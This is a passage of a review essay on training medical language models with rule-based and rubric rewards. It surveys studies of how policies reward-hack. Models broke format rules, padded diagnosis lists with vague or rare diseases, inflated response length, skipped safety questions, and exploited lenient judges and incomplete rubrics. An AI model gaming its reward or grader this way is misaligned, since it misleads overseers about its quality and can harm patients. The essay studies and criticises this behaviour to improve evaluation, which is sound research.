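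Rules can also catch serious errors in the use of health records. Warner and colleagues compared two Qwen models on tasks that require searching electronic health records. The larger model failed 70 tasks that the smaller one completed, and in 51 of them it had referred to the wrong patient. A program can detect that mistake by comparing two identifiers.

A model's score on checkable tasks is a limited guide to its performance on open-ended ones. Warner and colleagues rank 12 models by win rate, the share of other models that a model beats on each benchmark, averaged across benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first on the verifiable benchmarks but eighth on the open-ended ones. The choice of judges may partly explain this, because GPT-5 mini judged nearly all the open-ended benchmarks and two other OpenAI models ranked highest on them. However, another Gemini model was the second judge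 on many of these benchmarks, so bias towards a judge's own model family does not obviously explain Gemini's lower rank.

### What rule-based training has achieved

Warner and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on their own benchmarks, mixing questions from MedCalc-Bench, MedMCQA and MedCaseReasoning in equal parts. The model earned one point for a calculation within the tolerance, the right multiple-choice option, or a diagnosis that GPT-5 nano judged correct. Every ten training steps, they tested it on held-out questions from the same three sources, with the same formats and scoring.

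The team calls the run preliminary and reports curves of reward and test accuracy but no final scores. The run shows that the environments work for training, but it gives little evidence of how much medicine the model learned. The diagnosis test used 100 cases with one response each, so a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 5 points.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Med-U1*, give more detailed results. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on three kinds of task. For multiple-choice questions, the rule compared options. For calculations, it accepted a number within an allowed range or an exact match. For open text, it measured word overlap with a reference answer. The larger model's scores rose on every test:

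| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MEDiQ, multiple choice | 60.9 | 65.6 |
| EHRNoteQA, multiple choice about patient records | 39.1 | 52.9 |
| MedXpertQA, difficult multiple choice | 8.2 | 17.7 |
| MedCalc-Bench, calculations | 22.7 | 57.6 |
| Open text, Rouge-L | 20.0 | 39.2 |
| Open text, word-match score | 60.6 | 73.1 |

All of these tests used the same format as the training tasks and essentially the same rule as the reward. The gain in calculation is still convincing because a model rarely lands within a narrow numerical range by luck. Training the same model to imitate worked solutions raised its score only to 43.3.

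Some of the multiple-choice gains may come from learning the answer format. The untrained 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored below the untrained 7-billion version on all three multiple-choice tests, which is hard to explain by a lack of medical knowledge. Tarek and Beheshti (2025) report a clearer case in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*. An untrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 10% on four-option MedQA questions, below the 25% expected from random guessing, and about 60% of its responses broke the format rules. After fine-tuning and RLVR it scored 34%, and much of that rise must come from answers that the checker could now read.

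Zhang and colleagues also tested Med-U1 on the health questions in MMLU-Pro, which were not part of its training. The 7-billion-parameter model beat one trained by imitation in seven of eight subjects and tied in the other. This is good evidence that the skill extends to other exam questions, but these were also multiple choice and were again scored by a rule that compared options.

Training on medical images has followed a similar pattern. *Improving Medical Reasoning with Curriculum-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Rui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained first on closed questions, with an exact-match reward, and then on open questions with short reference answers. The paper reports accuracy gains of 11.4% on tests from the three training datasets and 5.7% on five other benchmarks. These tests also contained closed and short-answer questions, and each closed question again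 had a single right answer.

A medical model's scores are not always strong evidence about its reward. *Baichuan-M1* (Baichuan Inc., 2025) describes a model trained from scratch on 20 trillion tokens of text, with an increasing share of medical material and more than 100 billion tokens of synthetic medical reasoning. Its strong medical results reflect all of that training, so they cannot show what a rule-based reward would achieve by itself.

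### A request to renew a prescription

A rule that works for exams can fail in a clinic, as this invented case shows. A 70-year-old woman asks an automated assistant to renew her lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. She does not mention that she has been vomiting for two days. She is dehydrated, so the drug could harm her kidneys. The reference answer is "Pause the drug and check kidney function."

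A clinician might reasonably follow that answer, ask her to come in the same day, or phone her first. The key contains only one of these options, so a strict rule would reject the other two. A looser rule might accept any response that mentions pausing the drug, but that advice would be wrong for a healthy patient who sent the same request. If she also had heart failure, pausing the drug would carry its own risks.

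A response can also match the key and still be unsafe. Suppose the assistant tells her to pause the drug but not when to restart it, or which symptoms need urgent attention. A check for false statements would find none. Under the instructions Warner and colleagues wrote for judging open exam answers, missing information alone is not a "critical error", although it can count against the answer under another criterion. In this case, the omission could do more harm than a minor factual mistake.

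A reward of 1 or 0 also treats all wrong answers alike. Ordering an unnecessary blood test for a healthy patient would earn 0, and so would renewing the drug for a patient whose kidneys are failing. A designer can give each error its own penalty, but someone then has to decide how many unnecessary tests are as bad as one missed case of kidney failure.

The right answer may also change. If new guidance changed when patients should pause this drug, an outdated answer key would still reward the old advice in training and mark it correct in evaluation.

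Finally, an assistant could give the reference answer without asking about vomiting. A policy that always recommends a pause would get the full score here, but it would also give that advice to a patient who is well.

### Rewarding the action without the checks

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) tested for this last problem in simulated cases, including prescription renewals. The agent sees an incomplete case, asks about findings one at a time, and then commits to an action. Its reward is the value of that action for the patient's hidden condition, minus 0.03 for each question, so an action worth 0.90 earns 0.81 after three questions. Because a program generates the cases, the researchers could calculate the best possible strategy, which averages 3.9 questions for patients with chest or abdominal symptoms.

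They trained a small medical model, MedGemma 4B, on this reward alone, and another version with extra credit for informative questions. The extra credit was how much a question's answer reduced uncertainty about the hidden condition, measured as entropy. The final test used the original reward for every version.

| Policy | Average value | Value in high-risk cases | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
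| Before training | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| With credit for informative questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |

With the outcome reward alone, the average rose while the agent asked fewer questions and did worse on emergencies. Only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk, though, so those figures are illustrative rather than reliable estimates. The 35 moderate-risk cases give firmer evidence for the extra credit. With it, at least one of 12 attempts came close to the best strategy in 67% of those cases, compared with 38% under the outcome reward alone.

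The extra credit did not help with prescription renewals. After learning a careful procedure from examples, the model asked 2.8 questions per case. Reinforcement learning then cut this to 1.3 questions, or 1.6 with the extra credit. Average value rose from 0.318 to more than 0.41 with or without the credit, but value in the seven high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to below 0.05. The weight of the credit also needs tuning. On a third task, where the best strategy asks about 2.8 questions, a small weight led to 1.2 questions and a large one to 4.1.

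### Diagnoses that match too much

A policy can earn credit for the right disease name without making a useful diagnosis, even though case reports usually end with one confirmed disease to check against. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hua, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports two such failures from training a 7-billion-parameter model on pathology cases. The model gave diagnoses so broad that they matched many diseases, and it added rare diseases to its list for every case. The reward came from a larger Qwen model that compared each list with the confirmed diagnosis, so the loose matching was a judge's error. An exact-match rule would stop the vague names from scoring, but it would also reject legitimate synonyms.

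Hua and colleagues changed the reward in two ways. The first change makes it depend on the position of the right diagnosis. For a list of n diagnoses with the right one in position i, the reward is:

R = e^(−i/τ) / Σ e^(−j/τ), summed over j = 1 to n

The parameter τ controls how quickly the reward decreases as the correct diagnosis moves down the list. For the initial list, τ is 0.8, so a correct diagnosis in a list of five receives 0.71 if ranked first and 0.06 if ranked third. A simple reward for including the diagnosis would give 1 in both cases. Adding rare diseases at the end of the list therefore earns almost no reward if one of them is correct, but it also barely reduces the reward for a correct diagnosis ranked higher. A list of ten with the right diagnosis first still receives 0.71.

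The other change deducts 0.3 for diagnoses that contradict the case or are too vague. The judge checks for vagueness by comparing each diagnosis with diseases that the original doctors considered and ruled out. A diagnosis that also fits most of those diseases is too vague. Only 384 of the 959 training cases came with a list of ruled-out diseases, so the judge could not make this comparison for the rest.

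Compared with the simple reward, the position-based reward raised the accuracy of the final diagnosis from 31.4% to 38.2% and cut the average initial list from 9.56 diseases to 7.39. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the deduction. The best result also required a higher τ once test results were available, since keeping τ at 0.8 throughout gave an accuracy of only 32.5%.

Three models other than the one that supplied the reward judged the responses in the evaluation, although one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had also simulated examination results for the training cases. A human expert who reviewed 50 cases agreed fairly well with the judges (Cohen's kappa of 0.65 for final diagnoses and 0.72 for initial lists). But the size of the trained model's lead still depended on the judge. On initial lists for the English cases, it beat an untrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by 25.2 points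 with Qwen2.5-Max as judge, which is related to the training judge, and by 14.6 with GPT-5 as judge. On the Chinese cases, the leads were similar under both judges.

### Format rules and word overlap

Many medical training runs use a format reward like DeepSeek's, with one pair of tags for the reasoning and another for the answer. The designer wants the model to reason before it answers, but a format rule only checks where the text is. Tarek and Beheshti describe two ways models got around this rule in *Med-RLVR*, an earlier study of multiple-choice training. Some responses had only the answer in the reasoning section, and others had the reasoning outside the tags.

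Tarek and Beheshti's remedy subtracts points when the reasoning section resembles a list of answer-revealing phrases, or when too much text comes before it. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 MedQA questions and measured the share of responses that broke these rules:

| Model and test | Without the penalties | With the penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MedQA | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro health | 45% | 20% |
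| Llama, MedQA | 11% | 6% |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro health | 32% | 36% |

Violations fell in three of the four comparisons, but the test counted them with the same similarity measure and word limit as the penalties, so a model that learned to phrase an unsupported answer differently would also have improved its score. In a separate survey, people preferred the trained Llama model's responses to those of the original model. This test is more independent, but it cannot isolate the penalties' effect because the original model had received no fine-tuning.

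A more basic problem with word overlap is that it can give a correct answer a low score because it is worded differently from the reference. In one example from Med-U1, the reference was a full sentence stating that a fetus at term weighs about six times as much as the placenta. The model gave only the ratio, and BLEU scored it 0.01. Overlap can also give a high score to an answer that contradicts the reference. "The tumour is not malignant" contains every word of "The tumour is malignant" in the same order, and would score 0.89 against it on the usual form of ROUGE-L.

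Zhang and colleagues replaced BLEU with the average of ROUGE-L and a word-match score, and counted an answer as right if it passed a threshold. Both measures rose, as the earlier table shows, but because the model was trained on them, the increase doesn't establish that the answers became medically better. The 3-billion-parameter Med-U1 model beat DeepSeek-R1 on open text, by 39.7 to 27.5 on ROUGE-L, but trailed it by 28 points on MEDiQ's multiple-choice questions. Med-U1 had probably learned the expected wording and length. Zhang and colleagues credit its word-match score mainly to the format reward.

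Rui and colleagues' reward for open answers was 70% word overlap and 30% BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare meaning. They found that some reference answers did not fit their questions. For "How was the image taken?", the reference answer might contain "CT" in one case and "axial" in another, though both could be true of the same scan. They had a larger model rewrite such questions to make the expected answer clear. Their reported gains reflect the whole method, including this rewriting.

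### The case for narrow rules

Rules can still be useful in medicine despite these failures. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a survey of medical AI agents, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that medicine is unusually well suited to verifiable rewards because clinical work already contains many checks. A program can compare the tumour size in a report with the outline on the scan, or check that a follow-up interval falls within a guideline's range. Some checks come later, as when a tissue sample confirms or refutes a diagnosis made from an image. The patient's outcome is the most direct evidence, but it can take a long time to learn and depends on much besides the agent's decision.

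Narrow rules still seem the most reliable signal available for the parts of care they cover. They score a given response the same way every time, anyone can inspect them, and a wrong number rarely passes. Judges can handle a wider range of responses but have their own problems. Warner and colleagues found Gemini 3 Flash an excellent judge in general but "far too lenient" when giving numerical scores. When Tarek and Beheshti asked two judges to rate reward hacking in the same 50 medical responses, the correlation between the judges' ratings was zero for one model and slightly negative for the other.

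This argument supports a rule only for what the rule checks. A completeness check can accept a report with empty phrases in every field, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the resulting harm might not appear until months later. They recommend combining several unrelated checks and having people regularly review responses that scored well, though they offer this as advice, not a tested result.

Developers can also limit what a rule checks. A rule that rejects any dose above a drug's maximum is useful even though it cannot determine which lower dose is right. It becomes misleading if the reward counts every dose below the maximum as correct.

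## Medical rubrics used as reward and as test

A dose limit or a guideline interval covers only a small part of a conversation with a patient, so developers mostly rely on rubrics and judges for the rest. The best-known medical rubrics come from HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria for its 5,000 conversations. Each conversation has its own rubric, with about 11 criteria on average. A harder subset, HealthBench Hard, contains 1,000 of the conversations.

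Each criterion carries points, positive for something a good response does and negative for something it should avoid. A judge, officially GPT-4.1, decides which criteria apply to the response. The score is:

HealthBench score = (points of all criteria that apply) / (sum of the positive points)

The rubric for the dehydrated woman who asks to renew her lisinopril might give +10 for telling her to pause the drug, +5 for arranging a kidney test and −6 for recommending ibuprofen, which could harm her kidneys further. A response that tells her to pause the drug, omits the test and suggests ibuprofen for her aches scores (10 − 6)/15, or 0.27.

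Training runs often use a different formula, which gives credit for every negative criterion that the response avoids:

training score = (positive points earned + negative points avoided) / (sum of all points, ignoring signs)

The same response now scores 10/21, or 0.48. An empty response would score 0 under HealthBench's formula and 6/21, or 0.29, under this one.

The gap hardly affects training. If P is the total of the positive points, N the total size of the negative points and h the HealthBench score, the training score is (Ph + N)/(P + N). P and N are fixed for a given prompt, so the training formula only shifts and shrinks the HealthBench scores. GRPO's comparison within each group cancels both changes, so each response gets the same advantage under either formula.

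The choice of formula matters more to someone reading the results. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports one model's progress on HealthBench under both formulas. Its score rose 48% under the original formula, from 0.212 to 0.314, and 15% under the other, from 0.474 to 0.545.

### From rubric to reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents rubric rewards as a generalisation of RLVR. Its basic reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets. If the only criterion is that the answer matches the key, this is the ordinary RLVR reward.

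Paying physicians to write rubrics is expensive, so the team gave GPT-4o reference answers and had it write rubrics of 7 to 20 items for about 20,000 medical questions. They tried two ways of turning a rubric into a number. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion and a formula adds up the weights. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation worked better. Training with it raised HealthBench scores by up to 31%, in relative terms, over training with a judge that rated responses without a rubric.

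GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward in these runs and also scored HealthBench afterwards, which makes the size of the gains hard to trust. This overlap cannot easily explain why rubrics beat plain ratings, however, because both rewards came from the same judge. A version trained with rubrics on science questions also did up to 7% better than the plain-rating version on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice exam scored mainly by comparing letters, so some of the improvement did not depend on a judge's opinion.

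In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. The policy scored 23.9% when trained on plain ratings, 34.8% with the physicians' own rubrics, and 35.9% with rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers. The physicians' rubrics had no advantage even though the same physicians wrote the test, which suggests that the policy was not mainly learning their particular habits as rubric writers. Without reference answers, the model-written rubrics gave only 32.0%, so expert knowledge still mattered.

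### A model trained on its own grades

HealthBench itself soon became training data. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B on the 4,000 conversations outside HealthBench Hard, a set they call HealthBench Easy. The model acted as its own judge, writing four responses to each prompt, scoring them against the physicians' criteria and learning from the scores. This was partly to save time, since a separate judge had taken up 70–80% of each training step.

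The team tested the result on HealthBench Hard with GPT-4.1 as the evaluation scorer:

| Model | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.147 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B trained with a frozen copy of itself as judge | 0.446 |
| GPT-5 | 0.462 |
| Qwen3-32B trained on its own current grades | 0.500 |

An open model with 32 billion parameters outscored both o3 and GPT-5. Training and testing used different conversations and judge models, but the same group of physicians, style of criteria, instructions to the judge and, apart from a floor at zero, scoring formula. The criteria also repeat a good deal. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condensed the criteria for one of HealthBench's seven themes into 29 recurring principles, such as not inventing laboratory results. A policy trained on 4,000 of these rubrics can therefore learn much of what the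 other 1,000 require.

Qwen3-32B's leniency towards its own responses does not seem to explain the gain. Before training, it did grade them generously, giving them 0.288 on HealthBench Hard, nearly twice the 0.147 that GPT-4.1 gave them. But the score GPT-4.1 gave rose by 35 points with training, which the policy could not have achieved by exploiting errors that only Qwen makes.

Errors common to both judges could still have contributed. Ye and colleagues checked whether the model got worse at grading by comparing its verdicts with those of physicians, using macro-F1, which averages a judge's accuracy measure for met and unmet criteria. GPT-4.1 scores 0.709 on this test and the untrained Qwen3-32B scores 0.670. Qwen's score did not fall during training. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test uses a fixed set of responses, so it would not detect growing leniency towards the kind of response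 that the policy had learned to write.

I would not read the result as evidence that the trained model gives better medical advice than o3.

The model was trained on 4,000 conversations with this kind of rubric, while o3 and GPT-5, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, were not. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this kind of practice alone can explain large differences between models. Responses also grew until they reached the length limit, and the rubrics' score for communication quality dropped because the responses became less concise and readable. The experiment does show that a fairly small model can learn what HealthBench's physicians ask for, and that a second judge will confirm it.

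### Judge error and rubric omission

A response can score too high on a rubric either because the judge makes an error or because the rubric omits something. Suppose the lisinopril rubric has a criterion for saying when to restart the drug. If the response never says when and the judge still marks the criterion as met, the judge has made an error. If the judge marks every criterion correctly but the response also makes a false claim about another drug that no criterion mentions, the score is too high because of the rubric's omission, and a more accurate judge would not lower it.

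In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a team at Scale AI set out to measure the two separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts, using rubrics written by language models, and did the same with science questions. In each subject, one run took its reward from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another from a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. All other settings were identical.

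A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded responses to held-out prompts. The panel never supplied a reward. It used the same criteria and formula as the training judge, so any difference between their scores came from the judges. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and the strong judge on 92.1%.

The team's main measure is the *exploitation rate*. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not 25 steps earlier, and asked how many of these new credits all three panel members rejected:

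exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all new credits)

| Run | At first | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 39% | 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 63% | 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15–21% throughout | no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19–28% throughout | no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected about two-thirds of the newly rewarded points. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better. Their rejection rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

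A judge that errs at random also gives new credits that a panel would reject, so the flat 15–21% rate under the strong judge may be mostly ordinary error rather than something the policy learned. The rate can also rise just because real improvement has stopped while the number of false credits stays the same.

The scores themselves are therefore important supporting evidence. Under the weak judge, the medical reward kept rising to the end of training, while the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the evaluation scorer, showed the same turn:

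| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

A developer who watched only the weak judge's reward would have kept training at least 200 steps too long. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately produced the same divergence in six of eight runs by adding a known bias to a judge.

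The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. A common mistake was giving full credit when a response met only part of a compound criterion. Using a better judge therefore reduces the number of errors but does not make the remaining ones independent.

The Scale AI team also found a warning sign that requires no outside judge. They gave the policy the rubric, had it write a response, and compared the probability it assigned to that response with and without the rubric. A smaller difference means the policy's ordinary responses are more like those it writes with the rubric. Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other.

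When shown the medical rubric, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice the weak-judge run's best score without it. The model could evidently already write most of what the criteria required. Much of what rubric training teaches may be which points a grader will look for.

#### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

To look for omissions, the team compared responses from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model's responses on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair twice, once with the rubric and once without. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Since the same models judged both times, the reversal came from what they were asked to assess.

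The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model lost:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Responses had nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and contained more false claims. The team attributes this to rubrics that mostly reward what a response includes. Criteria for including a fact, a disclaimer or a style carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for verifying correctness or confirming that something is absent carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and slipped from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. Rubric writers can list the facts that a good answer should contain,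 but not all the ways an answer might be wrong.

This explanation is plausible but rests on correlations, because the team did not train another policy on rebalanced rubrics. No physician compared the responses, and the judges without a rubric were still given criteria. Their instructions listed conciseness as a quality and required them to rank a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer.

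HealthBench gives the explanation some support. Its rubrics are less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on correctness and absence. The reversal was also much weaker. Among HealthBench prompts with a clear majority on both sides, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 68%, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 57%. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

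Judge errors and omissions in the rubric both lowered quality in the medical runs. In ratings made without a rubric, overall quality fell by 2.26 points when the weak judge supplied the reward and by 0.95 when the strong judge did. Better judging therefore removed more than half of the loss, and the rubric is the most likely source of much of the rest.

### Whether a cheap judge is good enough

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) gives a more reassuring account. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on 3,600 HealthBench conversations, and on legal and financial tasks, using a dozen different judges. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored the evaluations, and the paper averages their scores. It also reports how well each training judge agreed with these three on a fixed set of responses, measured by F1, which combines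 precision and recall.

| Training judge | Agreement (F1) | 8-billion-parameter policy on hard HealthBench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 |

Agreement only loosely predicted the outcome of training. Gemma 4 26B did as well as its larger relative, while Qwen3 8B, with the same agreement, ruined the policy. Grading 1,000 tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. Averaged over medicine, law and finance, training with Gemma 4 26B produced 95% of the improvement achieved with the best judge in the pool. However, Plesner and colleagues chose it after seeing the results, and they never trained a policy with any of the expensive reference judges.

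The title is too strong for some of the paper's data. On a mixture of hard and easier HealthBench tasks, the smallest policy was worse after training than before with seven of the eleven judges that had completed runs. The study also did not repeat runs in a controlled way, so small differences between judges may be noise.

The paper conflicts less with the Scale AI study than the titles suggest. Scale AI's strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, is one of the inexpensive models in this paper, so a cheap judge isn't necessarily a weak one. The results are also fairly compatible. At the end of Scale AI's medical runs, the policy trained with the weak judge had kept 62% of the HealthBench gain that the strong judge produced. In the other paper, the cheapest judge captured 46% of the best available gain on the mixed HealthBench tasks and 70% on the hard ones. That paper focuses on how much the policy gained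 for the money, while Scale AI focuses on what the judge wrongly rewarded.

The two teams also looked for different things. Plesner and colleagues did not test for exploitation, and they measured each judge on fixed responses instead of responses from the policy trained with it. All three of their reference judges applied the same criteria as the training judge. They could therefore detect judge error but not an omission in the rubric, because an omission would have raised both the reward and the test score.

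The studies still differ on what makes a judge safe to train against. The Scale AI comparison of two judges suggests that higher agreement protects against exploitation, while the larger comparison shows that agreement alone predicts the result poorly. The second finding fits Egashira and colleagues' results for arithmetic checkers, where the kind of error mattered more than its frequency.

### Attempts to redesign the rubric

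Better rubrics should help if omissions cause part of the problem. An ordinary rubric gives a response 0 on a criterion whether it leaves out the required fact or gets it wrong. The judge in *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead gives +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content, and the reward is the average of these values.

Three language models independently propose the criteria. A fourth model reviews the proposals, and only those that all three models made are kept. In a comparison covering only 17 questions, two medical experts who did not know the source of the criteria rated 99.3% of these criteria as clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single model.

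The last change adds a judge that compares responses in pairs when all eight responses to a prompt earn the same reward, because such ties give GRPO no training signal. The judge reads each pair in both orders, and its preference counts only if it is the same both times.

Qwen3-32B supplied the rewards for a 4-billion-parameter policy, and GPT-4.1 was the evaluation scorer on HealthBench Hard:

| Reward | HealthBench Hard |
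|---|---|
| No training | 6.3 |
| Criteria from a single model | 23.6 to 26.0 |
| Criteria that three models agreed on | 32.7 |
| The same, with −1 for wrong content | 36.4 |
| The same, with pairwise comparison of ties | 39.0 |

This is a better-separated test than most, because training and evaluation use different judges and criteria from different sources. The trained policy also wrote the shortest responses of the variants compared. But correct points can still offset errors. A response with two correct points and one wrong one earns 1/3, the same as a response with one correct point and two omissions. Zhu and colleagues did not compare responses without a rubric, so they would not have seen the kind of reversal that Scale AI found.

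Their ablations also used only one training run each. Pairwise comparison apparently raised the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, from 44 to 75, although it affected only 90 of roughly 15,500 response groups. Chance variation between runs seems a more likely cause of most of that jump. Even the final policy scored below the untrained model's 87 on IFEval, and its score on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, had fallen from 76.4 to 71.8.

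In *Health-SCORE*, Yang and colleagues reuse their 29 principles across prompts to avoid the cost of writing a rubric for each one. A language model selects the principles relevant to each prompt, and the reward adds a point for each good behaviour and subtracts one for each bad behaviour before averaging. To avoid circular evaluation, they scored the trained models with the physicians' original criteria for each conversation. They report that these models were competitive with models trained on physicians' rubrics for individual prompts.

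The separation is only partial on HealthBench, since the 29 principles summarize HealthBench's own criteria. A policy that learns these principles learns the benchmark's standard for a good answer, including its omissions. The team's other test, a translated Chinese benchmark, CSEDB, is more independent because its criteria come from a different source and focus on safety and effectiveness.

#### Changing how the points add up

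*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) disputes the Scale AI team's explanation. It attributes the problem more to adding up points than to what the rubric leaves out. When each criterion earns points separately, a policy can miss the most important decision and make up the lost points on easy, minor criteria.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with Doubao-mini as the reward judge and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to score the evaluation. They scored HealthBench in two parts. *Coverage* is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, the kind of score most papers report. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear and not buried in text. Ordinary rubric training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy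 wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

Appropriateness scores also fell when the judge came from the same family as the reward judge, but they fell less, as would be expected if the evaluation were partly circular.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts a prompt's criteria into two to five groups that correspond to stages of care. A group earns its points only if the response meets all of its criteria. In the lisinopril case, suppose that pausing the drug is worth 10 points and a kidney test 5, and that advice on fluids and on home blood-pressure readings is worth 5 each. Pausing the drug and the kidney test form one group, and the two pieces of advice form another:

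| Response | Points added singly | Points by group |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses the drug and arranges the test | 15/25 = 0.60 | 15/25 = 0.60 |
| Arranges the test and gives both pieces of advice, but renews the drug | 15/25 = 0.60 | 10/25 = 0.40 |

Simple addition gives the two responses the same score, while grouping scores the dangerous one lower. ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if the response does something such as delaying urgent care, whatever else it contains.

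The researchers then changed one feature of the reward at a time. Each figure is an average over three training runs, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the scorer:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added singly | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| The same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| The same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
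| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter responses were hardly more appropriate, so length alone does not explain the fall. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that simple addition causes some of the harm. This does not rule out the Scale AI explanation, because about two-thirds of the loss remained and even ProRubric stayed well below the untrained model. In a separate experiment with the ordinary reward, adding an unnecessary high-risk medical test to a response did not lower its score, because the rubric omitted any criterion against it.

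The paper also repeated Scale AI's comparison without a rubric. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%, so the reversal holds for other judges and another policy. The two judges disagreed in science, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%, so removing the rubric does not make a judge a neutral measure of quality.

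Fine-tuning the same model on sample responses from the dataset that supplied the rubrics, with no reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3, higher than any of these rewards did. It also raised the full HealthBench score to 35.1, about the same as ProRubric's 34.7. But it lowered accuracy on the MedQA exam questions from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric left it unchanged.

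## A medical score that its authors call unsafe as a reward

HealthBench's rubrics grade what a model writes, but an agent with access to a hospital's systems can also do harm through what it orders. *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) tests for this in a simulated emergency department. The simulation holds 3,987 linked records of patients, staff, beds, drugs and protocols, in a format that real hospitals use. The agent has 24 tools for searching the records, ordering treatment, and discharging or transferring patients. Dent, a physician, adapted the design from Corecraft, a simulated computer-parts shop that Surge AI built to train customer-service agents.

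The benchmark has 195 tasks and 2,255 yes-or-no criteria, of which 515 are safety-critical. Many of the reasoning tasks involve two conditions that look alike but need different treatment. For example, chest pain may come from a heart attack or a tear in the aorta, and a blood thinner that helps with a heart attack can kill a patient with a tear. The safety-critical criterion in such a case is typically that the agent did not order the drug.

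HealthCraft checks its criteria in three ways. The environment logs every tool call, so a rule can search this audit log for, say, an order for a blood thinner. A judge from a different company than the agent's reads the whole run and decides 63.5% of the criteria. Finally, a text pattern can check, for example, that the discharge instructions mention when to come back.

The reward is the share of criteria that the agent meets, unless it fails a safety-critical one:

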